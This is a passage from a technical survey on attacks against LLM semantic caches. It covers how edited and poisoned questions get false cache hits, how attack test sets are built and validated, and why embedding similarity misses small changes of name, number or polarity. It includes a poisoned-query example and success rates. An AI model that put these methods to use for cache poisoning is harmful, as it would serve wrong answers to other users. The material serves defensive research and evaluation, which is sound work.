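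| Which city hosted the 1948 Summer Olympics? | London | Reject, same answer |
| Which city hosted the 2014 Summer Olympics? | None, since 2014 had only Winter Games | Reject, or store separately as a false premise |
| Which country hosted the 2016 Summer Olympics? | Brazil | Reject, two edits |

The 1948 candidate is the easiest to accept by mistake. Like the valid 2016 candidate, it is fluent and changes a single number, but London also hosted the 1948 Games, so the answer doesn't change. Entity substitution can fail in the same way. Changing "Olympics" to "Paralympics" names a different event, but London hosted both in 2012.

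To state the requirement exactly, write A(q) for the set of correct answers to a question q. A candidate q′ made from the original q should pass two tests:

A(q′) ≠ ∅ and A(q) ∩ A(q′) = ∅

The first test requires the new question to have an answer, which removes the 2014 candidate. The second requires that the two questions share no answer, which removes the 1948 candidate. The answers should come from a source other than the model that wrote the edit, because a model that wrongly places the 1948 Games in Paris would generate the bad candidate and then pass it.

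The surviving candidate must also be fluent and close to the original. Li and colleagues compare sentences using Jaccard similarity, which is the number of distinct words that two texts share, divided by the number of distinct words in the two together. The 2016 question shares six of eight words with the original and scores 0.75, even though it has the wrong answer. The good paraphrase has the right answer but shares only six of eleven words, so it scores 0.55.

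Kumar and Mishra set two automatic limits for their rewordings. Perplexity, which measures how badly a language model predicts a text, had to be below 50 according to GPT-2, an old OpenAI model. BERTScore, which compares the word embeddings of two texts, had to be above 0.85. In a test of similarity-based caches, a minimum similarity like this discards the edits that embeddings find easiest to tell apart, so the caches look weaker than they would on unfiltered edits. That is reasonable in a stress test, as long as the builder reports the filtering.

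The next check is for duplicates. A model given the same request twice will often propose 2016 both times, and only one copy is needed. Less obviously, an edited question may paraphrase another original question already in the set, such as one about the 2016 Olympics. A cache that matches the edited question to the stored answer "Rio de Janeiro" is then correct, but a simple scoring rule would record a successful attack.

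Finally, people check a random sample of the pairs. They should see the pairs in shuffled order, without the labels, and decide whether one answer would be correct for both questions. If about 5% of the labels are wrong, a sample of 100 pairs estimates that rate to within roughly 4 percentage points, and a sample of 800 to within 1.5 (at 95% confidence).

The builder should also report how often the annotators agree, after allowing for chance. Suppose two annotators each call 95% of pairs valid and agree on 94% of them. By chance, they would agree on 0.95² + 0.05² = 90.5%. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure that corrects for chance agreement, is then (0.94 − 0.905)/(1 − 0.905), or about 0.37. This indicates weak agreement on the few doubtful pairs, where agreement matters most.

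### How the published sets were built

Afiffy and colleagues took their original questions from RGB, a benchmark for systems that look up documents before answering. Each entry has a question, its answer, passages that support the answer, and related passages that are unhelpful or misleading. They made two test sets of 300 intents each, one by altering the questions with the MeTMaP transformations and the other by having GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025, make the four kinds of edit. The attack uses three edited questions per intent, 900 in all, against a cache that already holds 1,800 harmless question–answer pairs, or six per intent.

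They also varied the strength of the changes over three levels, which they call perturbation temperatures. The subtlest level produced the most cache hits.

For the GPT-4.1 set, the paper doesn't give the prompts, a validation rate or the number of questions of each type. It also doesn't describe a search for duplicates across intents, and the data are available only on request. Outside readers therefore can't tell how many of the 900 questions need a new answer. One of the paper's nine printed examples is the pair about Jason Semore's coaching job, in which both questions have the same answer. Nine examples are too few to estimate an error rate, but at least one such pair passed whatever checking took place.

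The 900 questions also provide less information than 900 unrelated questions would. Three edits of the same question share most of their words and will tend to succeed or fail together, which increases the statistical uncertainty.

Wang and colleagues documented their set, MeTMaP, much more fully. They drew on six public datasets of sentence pairs: the Stanford Contradiction Corpora, PAWS, VitaminC, Inference-is-Everything, HEROS and NevIR. For each of their eight relations, they assembled 5,000 triplets, each containing a base sentence, a positive and a negative, for a total of 40,000 triplets.

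One of three procedures produced the missing member of each triplet. For six relations, the source data already contained the base and the negative, and text-davinci-003, an OpenAI model from 2022, rewrote the base to make the positive. For inference generation, the data contained the base and the positive, and a model from the same family wrote the negative. For numbers, a program found a numeral in the base sentence and multiplied it by a random factor between 0 and 2, excluding 1.

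Random scaling always changes the number, but the result may not be sensible. For example, it moved the sewer system from 1865 to 3016. If the factor is uniformly distributed over its range, 1865 becomes a year between 0 and 3730, with about a one in 190 chance of landing within ten years of 1865. A real user is far more likely to ask about a neighbouring year. For the Olympics question, the method would nearly always produce a year without Summer Games. Other negatives are also flawed, such as a printed example of action substitution that turns "I think we know" into the ungrammatical "I think we be".

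Three annotators judged a sample of 800 triplets, 100 for each relation, and a majority vote decided each case. They first saw the three sentences in shuffled order and chose the two most similar in meaning. In 93.63% of cases they chose the base and the positive, as intended. They then chose the two most similar in structure, and this choice was as intended in 92.75% of cases. Both choices were as intended in 86.5% of cases.

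These percentages measure how often the majority matched the design, not how often the annotators agreed with one another. The question about meaning was also a comparison, so an annotator could pair the base with the positive while thinking that the negative meant nearly the same thing.

Wang and colleagues excluded the triplets that failed, 108 of the 800 in the sample. No person had looked at the other 39,200, and if they fail at the same rate, about 5,300 faulty triplets stayed in the experiments.

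Test sets also need harmless questions, to show how many good matches a defence rejects. For this, *LaCache* (2026) uses 500 pairs, each containing a query and a paraphrase of it by OpenAI's gpt-5-mini. The queries come from MS MARCO, a large collection of real searches. Real queries suit this test better than benchmark questions because people type them with the vagueness and odd phrasing that a cache has to handle.

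### Controlled generation

An LLM rewriting a question freely can make any kind of edit in any wording, so it produces the most natural and varied questions. But nothing in the process ensures that the new question has a different answer. Three methods with more control over the generation make a different answer more likely, but each covers a narrower range of questions.

In *Sentence Smith*, Li and colleagues change a sentence by editing its meaning graph. A separate model then classifies whether the new sentence contradicts the old one, follows from it or does neither. They keep the pair only if this model gives contradiction a probability above 90%.

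They apply all five of their rules to the sentence "I'm happy that things are going so well". Adding a negation and substituting an antonym both produce sentences that pass the check. Removing the speaker yields "Happy things are going so well", which they discard because the checking model assigns a 96.2% probability that it follows from the original. The role swap and the hypernym substitution also fail.

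Nearly all pairs that pass the strict filter are valid. Two annotators each judged 200 pairs and found a changed meaning in 98–100% of them, depending on the annotator and the source dataset. The trade-off is lower fluency, which they rated worse than the original's in 34–45% of pairs. Some edits are badly garbled, such as one that changes the name of the British politician David Willetts to "David Blankts". A cache defence could reject such a sentence for its spelling without detecting the change in meaning.

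The filter also narrows the range of edits. Negations and antonyms make up about two-thirds of the final pairs, and none of the five rules is designed to swap names or numbers. Adding such rules would not be enough, because the contradiction test would reject valid numeric edits. For example, "The 2012 Games took place in London" and "The 2016 Games took place in Rio de Janeiro" are both true, so they don't contradict each other. A filter for questions has to compare the answers to the original and edited versions.

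*Numeric remapping.* Barker, Lakha and colleagues (2026), in *Testing LLM Arithmetic Reasoning Generalization with Automatic Numeric-Remapping Attacks*, compute the new answer instead of looking it up. In their main example, Natalia sells clips to 48 friends in April and half as many in May, and the question asks for the total. An LLM expresses the problem as a formula:

total = april + april / divisor

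Code computes 48 + 48/2 = 72 and confirms that this matches the known answer. The LLM then proposes new values, 30 and 5, and code computes 30 + 30/5 = 36. Finally, the LLM lists the exact phrases to replace, and code replaces them, so "half as many" becomes "a fifth as many". A version in which Natalia sold "5 clips in May" would be invalid because its answer is 35, not 36.

Even here, changing the numbers doesn't always change the answer. With 60 and 5, the formula again gives 60 + 60/5 = 72. The method gives a reliable new answer, but someone building a set of edited questions would still have to check that it differs from the old one.

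Keeping the wording consistent is harder. A problem about chairs mentions "a capacity of two people each" and later says that the rest "each had two people". If only the first phrase changes, the text no longer fits the computed answer. Barker and colleagues therefore ran a strict automatic audit at the end. On GSM8K, which contains wordy school problems, 732 of 1,885 items (38.83%) survived the whole process. On MAWPS and MultiArith, whose problems are shorter and more regular, 93.94% and 96.12% survived. These retention rates don't measure validity, because a strict audit also discards good items, and Barker and colleagues acknowledge that subtle errors may remain without a full manual check.

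The method works only where a formula connects the numbers to the answer. Most questions people ask a chatbot or a search engine have no such formula. For example, no formula links 2016 to Rio de Janeiro.

*Entity swaps.* The oldest approach draws a replacement from a list. *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering* (2021) replaces the answer in a passage with another entity of the same type, such as one person with another. One variant controls how well known the replacement is. *Faithfulness-QA* (2026) makes same-type swaps at scale, using a bank of 76,953 entities that a program extracted from Wikipedia passages. Both change only the passages, but the same lists could supply new names for a question.

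However, the types are too coarse for that purpose. Replacing "Abraham Lincoln" with "Marie Curie" in "Who succeeded Abraham Lincoln as president?" keeps the type, a person's name, but the resulting question makes no sense.

Kumar and Mishra let an LLM choose the replacement and use a knowledge graph to check it. Their main experiments use rewordings that keep the answer, but a side experiment replaces the entity that the question is about. The prompt requires the new entity to come from the same domain, exist in Freebase (a large public knowledge graph), and have its own answer to the question. Although they checked that the entity existed, 1,611 of 3,531 swapped questions (45.6%) had no answer on ComplexWebQuestions, where an answer takes two to four steps through the graph. On WebQSP, where it takes one or two, every swapped question had an answer.

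A builder therefore has to check whether the model followed the prompt's instruction. The problem was detectable from the graph, so a builder could keep the 1,920 ComplexWebQuestions items that had an answer and discard those whose answer had stayed the same. Each remaining edited question would then have a recorded answer, which free rewriting does not provide.

A missing link in the graph doesn't prove that a question has no answer in the world, and this copy of Freebase dates from August 2015, so it lacks anything more recent. A set built this way will lean towards established facts about well-documented entities.

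A builder can also combine the approaches by having an LLM propose natural edits of every type, then using a separate lookup, calculation or search to establish each answer. This could keep most of the variety of free rewriting, but checking the answers would take more work than writing the questions.

### Paraphrases that drift

The best figures on paraphrase errors come from Afiffy and colleagues, who compared GPT-4.1 with Gemma-3 1B, a much smaller Google model that they had trained on about 600 examples. Each model paraphrased 100 questions from seven domains, five or six times each. The team chose questions whose meaning shifts easily and scored the paraphrases by hand.

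| Measure | GPT-4.1 | Tuned Gemma-3 1B |
|---|---|---|
| Kept the intent | 96.5% | 94.8% |
| Kept the entities | 97.5% | 92.1% |
| Kept dates and times exact | 98.0% | 91.7% |
| Kept the level of detail | 93.0% | 96.1% |
| Repetition | 12.0% | 8.5% |
| Variety of word pairs, from 0 to 1 | 0.78 | 0.83 |
| Followed the output format | 100% | 98.3% |

If each percentage covers about 550 paraphrases, the 1.7-point gap in intent could easily be chance. The gaps for entities and dates are too large to be chance, and they matter more here because a paraphrase that loses its year or changes a name is an edited question with the wrong label. Afiffy and colleagues prefer the small model for adding paraphrases to a cache, where variety and low cost are useful, but GPT-4.1 looks like the better choice for building a test set.

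The scores also depend on a strict reading of "intent". Afiffy and colleagues give an example in which GPT-4.1 failed by rewording a question about the winner of the 2022 Citrus Bowl, an American college football game, as "Who defeated their opponent in the 2022 Citrus Bowl?" The team that won is the team that defeated its opponent, so a cache could safely reuse the answer. Elsewhere the scoring was lenient. Gemma failed to keep the entities in 7.9% of cases but lost the intent in only 5.2%, so at least 2.7% of its paraphrases lost an entity and still counted as keeping the intent. A test set for caches needs a narrower criterion, which is whether the stored answer is still correct.

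### Edits that change nothing

LLMs seem less reliable at deliberately changing meaning than at preserving it. *AdvERSEM* (Dhole, Chandradevan and Agichtein, 2025) used OpenAI's 2024 model GPT-4o for every step of its method, which turned factual claims into graphs, edited the graphs, wrote new claims and judged whether each new claim had the intended relation to the original. Human annotators agreed with the final label for 23 of 24 edits meant to preserve a claim's truth, but for only 13 of 33 edits meant to reverse it.

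The second sample is small, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about 25% to 56%. It also mixes clear negations with hedges such as "might" and "doubts", which people can reasonably disagree about. But even 56% would be unacceptable for a test set. Dhole and colleagues drew the same conclusion and made a separate set of 200 claims, which they corrected by hand.

The wording of their check may have contributed. For reversed claims, the prompt says that the two statements "are expected to reflect contradictory positions" before asking whether they do, which may bias the judge towards a yes. For preserved claims, the paper describes testing whether each claim entails the other, but the prompt checks only that they don't contradict each other, so two unrelated statements would pass.

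The same check also rejected many edits that should have been simple. In one of their training sets, GPT-4o could add a negation to 68% of the claims, but only 7% of the claims had a negated version that passed. Adding "not" to a plain factual claim nearly always contradicts it, so the rejection of about nine in ten negations suggests that the graph editing, the rewriting or the judging went wrong. Of the edits meant to preserve a claim's truth, 65–76% passed.

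Newer models probably make fewer of these mistakes, but a model can still write a flawless question while being wrong about the facts.

### How wrong labels distort the attack success rate

Suppose that a share e of the questions labelled as edited in fact keep the original answer. Let a be the rate at which true edited questions get through a defence, and p the rate for the mislabelled ones. The measured attack success rate M is then

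M = (1 − e)a + ep

and it differs from the true rate a by e(p − a).

This error may be small for a cache that uses only an embedding threshold. The embedding reflects the wording, so the 1948 and 2016 versions of the Olympics question are almost equally close to the original. If 60% of each group passes the threshold, then p = a, and the measured rate is correct for any value of e.

Label errors distort the measured rate much more for a good defence. Suppose 10% of the labels are wrong and a defence accepts only 2% of true edited questions. It also accepts 95% of the mislabelled ones, as it should, because the stored answer is correct for them. The measured rate is 0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 95% = 11.3%, more than five times the true rate. Even a perfect defence would have a measured rate of 10%. Label errors therefore make strong defences harder to tell apart and understate their improvement over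 weak ones.

If the error rate e is known but p is not, the true rate must lie between (M − e)/(1 − e) and M/(1 − e). Afiffy and colleagues report that 20.3% of the GPT-4.1 edits got past their proposed defence, SAFE-CACHE. If a tenth of those edits had kept the original answer, the true rate could be between 11.4% and 22.6%. The tenth is an assumption, and replacing it with a measurement would require a validation rate.

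Drifted paraphrases cause a different error. If "Which country hosted the 2012 Summer Olympics?" counts as a harmless version of the original, a defence that correctly refuses to answer "London" is marked wrong. If the builder also loads that paraphrase into the cache with the answer "London", the cache contains a false entry before the attack begins. At GPT-4.1's drift rate of 3.5%, a set of 1,800 harmless questions would include 63 drifted paraphrases. The number could be lower, since the comparison used questions chosen for being easy to distort.

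The mix of edit types affects the overall pass rate even when every label is correct. Suppose that 80% of numeric edits and 40% of polarity edits get past a cache. A set with equal numbers of each gives an overall rate of 60%, while a set that is four-fifths polarity edits gives 48%. A filter like the one in *Sentence Smith*, which favours negations and antonyms, could lower the rate in this way even if the cache stayed the same. Overall rates from two sets are therefore comparable only if the sets have a similar mix or the researchers report each type separately.

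## Why an edited question stays close to the original

An embedding model gives the chemistry and physics questions from the Nobel example similar vectors for two reasons. It combines the vectors of all the words into one, so changing a single word has little effect on the result. Its training also mostly rewards it for capturing what a text is about, which a small edit hardly changes.

### From many word vectors to one

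A modern embedding model splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and starts with one vector for each. A stack of layers then adjusts each token's vector using the vectors around it, so "bank" gets a different vector beside "river" than beside "loan". After the last layer, the model reduces the token vectors to a single vector for the whole text, a step called pooling. Mean pooling averages the token vectors. CLS pooling keeps only the vector of a special marker at the start of the text, and many models built on LLMs keep only the last token's vector.

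The usual training method is contrastive learning. The model receives a batch of text pairs that belong together, such as a search query and a relevant passage. For each text, training raises the similarity to its partner and lowers the similarity to everything else in the batch. For a text u with partner v⁺, a common loss, the quantity that training reduces, is

loss = −log [ exp(cos(u, v⁺)/t) / Σ exp(cos(u, v)/t) ]

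The sum runs over the partner and all the other texts v in the batch, and t is a small constant, say 0.05. Suppose the partner scores 0.9 and 63 texts on unrelated subjects score 0.1 each. The loss is then about 0.000007, so training on this example barely changes the model, even if its vectors record only the subject. If the batch also contained an edited question with a score of 0.95, the loss would be about 1.3, and training would push the two questions' vectors apart. A random batch rarely contains a text that similar. Developers can deliberately add texts that are hard to tell from the right search result, called "hard negatives", but these are usually not one-word edits of that result.

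The scales used to evaluate these models also neglect negation. Cao (2025), in *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings*, points out that a standard scale for rating sentence similarity runs from "different topics" to "completely equivalent", with levels for shared details in between, but doesn't account for negation. "The horse is white" and "The horse is not white" share a topic and nearly all their details, so it is unclear what score they should get.

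### A ten-word example

The effect of averaging is easy to calculate in a simplified case. Suppose a question has ten words whose vectors w₁ to w₁₀ all have length 1 and are at right angles to one another, so any two different words have a similarity of 0. The embedding of the question is their average:

s = (w₁ + w₂ + … + w₁₀)/10

An editor now replaces one word with another whose similarity to it is 0.6, as might be the case for "chemistry" and "physics". The new word is at right angles to the other nine. Each unchanged word contributes 1 to the comparison and the changed one contributes 0.6, out of a possible 10:

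cos = (9 + 0.6)/10 = 0.96

A paraphrase replaces four words with near-synonyms, each with a similarity of 0.7 to the word it replaces:

cos = (6 + 4 × 0.7)/10 = 0.88

The wrong question therefore scores higher than the right one, which is the ordering that no threshold can repair. Each synonym is closer to its original word than "physics" is to "chemistry", but the paraphrase has four replacements and the edit has one. In general, if a question has n words and someone replaces k of them at similarity r, the result is

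cos = 1 − k(1 − r)/n

Replacing one word with a completely dissimilar one still leaves a ten-word question with a similarity score of 0.90 and a twenty-word question with 0.95. A paraphrase of the ten-word question that replaces one word with another of 0.7 similarity scores 0.97, higher than the edited question. Whether an edited question outscores a paraphrase therefore depends on how freely people reword their questions.

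By the same arithmetic, adding an unrelated word gives a cosine similarity of 10/√110, or about 0.95, because the new word's vector is perpendicular to the original question's vector.

| Change to the ten-word question | Cosine similarity to the original |
|---|---|
| Two words trade places | 1.00 |
| One word replaced at similarity 0.6 | 0.96 |
| One unrelated word added, such as "not" | 0.95 |
| One word deleted | 0.95 |
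| Four words replaced at similarity 0.7 | 0.88 |

In real models, each token's vector depends on its neighbours, so changing "chemistry" to "physics" also shifts the vectors of "Nobel" and "prize", and swapping the positions of two words no longer gives a perfect score. Real word vectors also aren't at right angles to each other, so even unrelated texts can score well above 0. When Cao tested sentence pairs that people had rated as almost entirely dissimilar, most models scored them between 0.2 and 0.8, and the E5 family scored them between 0.6 and 1. Scores from different models therefore can't be compared with each other.

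Most importantly, real models don't weight all words equally. Suppose the decisive word, "chemistry", counts three times as much as each of the others. The edit then scores 14.4/18, or 0.80, while a paraphrase that keeps "chemistry" and replaces four other words scores 16.8/18, or 0.93, so the paraphrase now correctly ranks above the edit. Averaging therefore makes small edits hard but not impossible to detect, and detection depends largely on whether the model learned in training which words matter.

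Changing the pooling method doesn't remove the problem. Zhang and colleagues tested poisoned cache entries under CLS and mean pooling, adjusting the threshold so that harmless questions matched equally often under both. With the small MiniLM model, 67% of the poisoned entries passed the threshold under CLS pooling and 54% under mean pooling. With e5 and gte, at least 95% passed under either method. Those entries contain added instructions, so the percentages don't apply directly to edited questions.

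### What MeTMaP measured in 2024

Wang and colleagues measured the effect on 29 embedding models. They combined each model with seven distance metrics and tested the resulting 203 configurations on the 40,000 MeTMaP triplets.

In each trial, the base sentence is the query, and a configuration must choose between a positive that shares its meaning and a negative that shares more of its structure. The configuration is correct if it places the positive closer to the base. It has no threshold, so it can't reject both candidates.

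The best configuration was correct 41.51% of the time, and 120 of the 203 configurations scored below 20%. Guessing would give 50%, so the distances were informative but usually favored the wrong candidate. With a configuration that is 20% accurate, always picking the farther candidate would be right 80% of the time. The distances consistently track something other than meaning, presumably surface form.

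The models could usually compare sentences correctly when the topics differed. In a control test, Wang and colleagues replaced each negative with the positive from a neighbouring triplet, so the wrong candidate was usually about something else. On this test, 177 configurations scored above 95%, and the worst scored 58.97%. A model can pass this control by matching topic alone, as contrastive training would lead one to expect. The original triplets were also solvable, since models that read both sentences together did far better on them.

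In the same test on three real vector databases with default settings, Annoy and ScaNN each fell from 99.72% in the control to 37.72%, and Chroma fell from 70.28% to 23.80%. Annoy and ScaNN share a default embedding model and distance metric, and their identical scores suggest that the rest of the database software makes little difference.

These results are now mainly of historical interest. Several of the 29 models were never trained to compare sentences, including plain BERT and RoBERTa and several versions of Meta's LLaMA, and none is newer than 2023. The number 203 also overstates how many separate tests there were. For vectors of length 1,

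‖u − v‖² = 2 − 2 cos(u, v)

so Euclidean and cosine distance always pick the same candidate. Wang and colleagues normalised their vectors, and if that means scaling them to length 1, these two metrics are duplicates. The triplets are also deliberately hard, so an accuracy of 20% doesn't mean that a cache would be wrong on 80% of ordinary questions.

With cosine distance, word swaps were among the edits closest to the base sentence for 21 of the 29 models, number changes for 16, object substitutions for 12 and action substitutions for 10. These counts add up to more than 29, so evidently more than one kind of edit can count for each model. Negation and word deletion moved the vector farther. For single-word edits, the paraphrase was typically farther from the base sentence than the edited sentence was.

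Wang and colleagues attribute the order to how much each edit disturbs sentence structure. The ten-word example gives the same order, with word swaps at 1.00, replacements at 0.96, and added or deleted words at about 0.95. This suggests that, of the four kinds of edited question, changes of name and number are the hardest to detect, and that negations are somewhat easier because they usually add a word. An antonym is a replacement, so it should be closer to a change of name in difficulty, although the MeTMaP category for negative expressions combines antonyms with negations.

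### Polarity in newer models

Cao tested eight general-purpose models from 2023 and 2024 and two older ones. One example uses the headline "Polar bear DNA may help fight obesity". Human raters gave a reworded version, "Polar bear study may boost fight against obesity", a similarity of 0.96 out of 1. In a comparison of nine models, eight scored a negated version as closer to the original than the reworded one, and the ninth scored them equally. With gte-base, the negation scored 0.94 and the rewording 0.82.

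That example is worse than average. Across all the pairs that people rated as near-equivalent, the eight models placed the true paraphrase closer to the original than the negation 77% of the time, with individual models between 73% and 84%. Among pairs rated from 0.6 to 0.8, the negation was closer 52% of the time. The newer models are therefore much better than the MeTMaP results suggest, but they still get almost a quarter of the near-equivalent pairs wrong.

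Li and colleagues ran a similar forced choice on another 29 models, using the sentences they had edited through meaning graphs. This table gives the share of cases in which the edited sentence scored at least as high as the paraphrase:

| Edit | Edited sentence scored as high or higher |
|---|---|
| Antonym | 31.0% |
| Negation | 29.2% |
| Role swap | 20.8% |
| Detail removed | 10.3% |
| More general term | 8.7% |

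The more words a paraphrase changes, the more often the edited sentence scores closer to the original than the paraphrase does, as in the ten-word example. The test compared 29 models on two sets of paraphrases. In one set, paraphrases shared most of their words with the original, with an average word-overlap score of 0.9. In the other, written by ChatGPT, the average was 0.4. Every model did worse on the second set. The best, sentence-t5-large, fell from 0.95 to 0.80 on a combined accuracy score, and all-MiniLM-L12-v2 fell from 0.92 to 0.56.

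A model's rank on MTEB, the standard benchmark for embedding models, only moderately predicts its rank on this test. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.54, and the model with the best MTEB rank of the 29 finished in the bottom half. An operator who picks a cache's embedding model from the top of MTEB may therefore get one that doesn't reliably distinguish a slightly edited question from the original.

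Michail and colleagues, by contrast, found that negation was the easiest edit to detect in all three of their datasets. Role swaps, antonyms and more general terms were harder, with no consistent order among them. The researchers compared a sentence in another language with its English counterpart and with an edited version of that English sentence. The models they tested include Google's EmbeddingGemma and Alibaba's Qwen3-Embedding, both from 2025.

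The two tests may disagree because their sentences share different amounts of wording with the query. In the experiment by Li and colleagues, the edited sentence shares nearly all its words with the query and the paraphrase shares fewer, so meaning has to affect the vector more than wording does. A negation may change the vector noticeably and still change it less than a paraphrase does. In the cross-lingual test, neither English sentence shares much wording with the query, so a difference in meaning is enough to separate them. A semantic cache in one language is more like the first test, so the figures from Li and colleagues are the better guide.

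The cross-lingual results also show that a smaller model can be more precise than a bigger one. Qwen3-Embedding improved from 69% to 80% accuracy as its size grew from 0.6 billion to 8 billion parameters, but LaBSE, a much smaller model from before 2023, reached 88%. LaBSE's developers trained it to find matching translations and included hard negatives, which suits this test. The Qwen models scored lower even though Michail and colleagues prefixed their input with an instruction to represent every detail. LaBSE did less well in the English-only test, where it came 16th of 29.

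### Numbers in newer models

Numbers are a harder case than negation. *Revealing the Numeracy Gap* (Deng, Duan and colleagues, 2025) introduced EmbedNum-1K, a set of 1,000 financial questions, each with two candidate answers. For the question "Who owns over 15% of the company?", one answer gives Alice a 20% stake and the other gives her 5%. An embedding model passes if it places the question closer to the correct answer. Average accuracy across 13 models and 18 ways of writing numbers was 54%, compared with 50% for guessing. Models built on LLMs averaged 56% and smaller models 51%.

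Accuracy depended heavily on the number's format, averaging 62% for simple decimals such as 0.8 and 50.0%, exactly chance, for four-digit whole numbers. This suggests that numeric drift may be hard to detect in years, most of which have four digits. Deng and colleagues suspect that the low accuracy is partly due to models splitting long numbers into several tokens. Spelling numbers out as words helped most models slightly, but accuracy stayed low.

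However, this task is harder than telling two numbers apart. The model must also represent what "over 15%" requires, so a failure could come from either part. The models did markedly better on "above" questions than on "below" questions, as would happen if they tended to favour the larger number regardless of the question. Such a model would be right on one half of the set and wrong on the other, and would average near 50% even though its vectors clearly distinguished the numbers.

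A smaller experiment by Deng and colleagues is closer to numeric drift. They wrote 1,000 copies of a sentence about the size of John Smith's shareholding, each with a different number from 1 to 1,000, and compared each copy with the next using Qwen3-Embedding-8B. The similarity scores were all close to 1. When they removed the sentence and compared the bare numbers, the scores were lower and more spread out. Two questions about neighbouring years differ in much the same way as two consecutive copies of the sentence, so this result suggests that a recent, large embedding model would give them nearly the same vector. The experiment included no paraphrases, so it doesn't show how their scores would compare.

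Longer texts dilute an edit further, as the formula predicts for larger n. The models that Michail and colleagues tested were about 15% less accurate on paragraphs than on single sentences, although the edit changed only one sentence in each case. When Deng and colleagues cut the financial context from their questions, leaving "Which number is above 200?", most models improved. A long question with background details is therefore more likely to get a false hit than a short one.

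### Names and categories

The evidence on entity substitution is older and less direct. The clearest measurement is still the 2024 result for object substitution, which mixes names with common nouns and pronouns. *Knowledge Editing for Multi-Hop Question Answering Using Semantic Analysis* (2025) reports that embeddings make it hard to distinguish entities with similar names from identical entities. In its comparison of 500 pairs, cosine similarity separated the two groups much more clearly than the dot product, which also depends on vector length. But pairs that name the same entity are easier to distinguish from near matches than loose paraphrases are, so this result may not carry over to a cache.

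There is even less evidence on category substitution. None of the tests above changes what a question asks for, as when "director" becomes "composer". The closest edit replaces a term with a more general one, and Li and colleagues found that this fooled the models in only 8.7% of cases. That figure is a poor guide to category edits for two reasons. First, a category edit keeps the level of generality the same. Second, their filter kept only edits that clearly contradicted the original. A more general statement usually follows from the original, so the surviving pairs were unusual. Michail and colleagues used a looser filter and found general terms about as hard as antonyms.

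Object substitution in MeTMaP includes changing one school subject to another, but MeTMaP does not report results for those changes separately, so it is unclear how hard category edits are for current models. The ten-word example suggests they are hard when the two categories have similar word vectors, as two sciences or two film jobs probably do.

### Lost information and unused information

A defence could use a more sophisticated comparison than cosine similarity to separate edited questions from paraphrases. Zhang and colleagues argue that any defence that compares the same two embeddings is still limited, because it can't recover information that the embeddings dropped.

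Their argument uses mutual information, written I(A; B), which measures in bits how much knowing B reduces uncertainty about A. Let X be everything the cache has in text form, namely the stored question k, the new question q and the stored answer y. Let Z be the pair of embeddings, E(k) and E(q), and let Y be the label that says whether the hit is valid. The embeddings are computed from the text, so they can't contain anything about Y that the text lacks. The chain rule for mutual information then gives

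I(Y; Z) = I(Y; X) − I(Y; X | Z)

The last term is the information about validity that the text adds once the embeddings are known. Suppose that half of all hits are valid and that the text always determines whether a hit is valid. The label then carries 1 bit. If the best possible use of the embeddings gives 80% confidence in each case, they provide about 0.28 bits of information about the label. No method that sees only Z can recover the remaining 0.72 bits.

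The formula is correct, but it proves a limit only if the last term is greater than zero, meaning that the embeddings lost some information. If every question had its own distinct vector, the two embeddings would identify both questions exactly and lose no information about them, however close together the vectors were. A vector is large enough for this, since 384 numbers at 32 bits each hold 12,288 bits and a question of 60 characters needs at most about 480.

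In the ten-word example, swapping two words leaves the average unchanged, so no later calculation from that average could tell the two questions apart. Replacing "chemistry" with "physics" does change the average. The cosine is still high, at 0.96, but a method that compared the questions along the right direction could detect the difference.

Several results suggest that real embeddings are often in the second situation. Cao left the embedding models unchanged and altered only how their vectors were compared. Cao calculated how much each position in the vector favoured paraphrases over negations in a training set, then gave the helpful positions more weight in the cosine. On a hard test with three candidates that combine negations and antonyms, where guessing would give 33%, average accuracy for the eight newer models rose from 59% to 75% with weights learned from 1,000 examples. The extra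 16 points must come from information already in the vectors. Weights learned from simple negations added only about 2 points on the same test, so the useful positions depend on the type of edit.

*Similarity Is Not Logic* (2026) finds a similar pattern in models that match text to images, where adding "not" to a concept shifted its embedding by 31% of the embedding's length, in a fairly consistent direction across concepts. If both vectors have length 1, a shift of that size still leaves a cosine similarity of 1 − 0.31²/2, or about 0.95. Balogh (2026), in *A Symmetry-Matching Approach to Blind-Spot Reduction in Sparse Autoencoders*, likewise distinguishes between whether a language model's internal states contain a difference, such as 3 doses against 8, and whether they arrange it well for later use.

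Deng and colleagues tried to predict a number's value from the embedding with a linear regression. They report adjusted R² values between 1.01 and 4.98, although this measure of fit normally can't exceed 1. It can do so when a vector has more dimensions than there are test examples, and a higher value then means a worse fit. If the test used 300 answers, a score of 1.01 for the models with 4,096 dimensions corresponds to an ordinary R² of roughly 0.8 to 0.9. The large models' embeddings would then contain most of the information about the number, even though cosine similarity makes little use of it. Deng and colleagues drew the opposite conclusion, that numbers are easier to recover from the smaller models.

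Zhang and colleagues tested their claim by training classifiers to predict whether a cache hit was valid. They evaluated the classifiers on a type of attack they had left out of the training data, in which the attacker works a wrong answer into the question. For example, "What date did Samuel Blackwell die, 1945?" led the LLM to give a date in 1945. They set each classifier to reject about 5% of harmless hits. A classifier given only the two question embeddings blocked 61.5% of the poisoned hits, while one also given the embedding of the stored answer blocked 76.3%.

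The LLM had always chosen its most likely next token, so each stored question fully determined its answer. Zhang and colleagues therefore conclude that the extra 14.8 points came from information in the question's text that its embedding had lost, which goes a little too far. If the embedding identified the question uniquely, it would also determine the answer, and the classifier would just have failed to work it out. Working it out would be hard for a simple linear classifier, which would have to reproduce the work of an LLM. A small neural network gave the same ordering, which makes the result more robust but does not answer this objection. The test does show that two ordinary classifiers could not extract this information from the embedding, which is what matters to someone building a defence today.

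The same experiment shows that the embeddings contain information about attacks that plain cosine similarity doesn't use. A stricter cosine threshold, with the same limit on rejecting harmless hits, reduced the attack's success rate from 30.0% to 22.0%, blocking about 27% of the poisoned hits. The classifier blocked 61.5% using the same two embeddings. However, it was trained on labelled attacks, which contain added text that edited questions lack, so 61.5% is not an estimate of how many changes of name, number, polarity or category it would block.

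## How often edited questions get past a single-question cache

Most of the tests in the previous section had a model choose between two sentences, without a cache or a threshold. Afiffy and colleagues tested edited questions against an embedding-only cache modelled on GPTCache. By their measure, 52.77% of the edits made with MeTMaP transformations succeeded, as did 59.2% of those written by GPT-4.1. Because they define success in an unusual way, these figures are a better guide to how often an edited question matches a stored one than to how often an attacker can give other users wrong answers.

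### What the attacker knows and does

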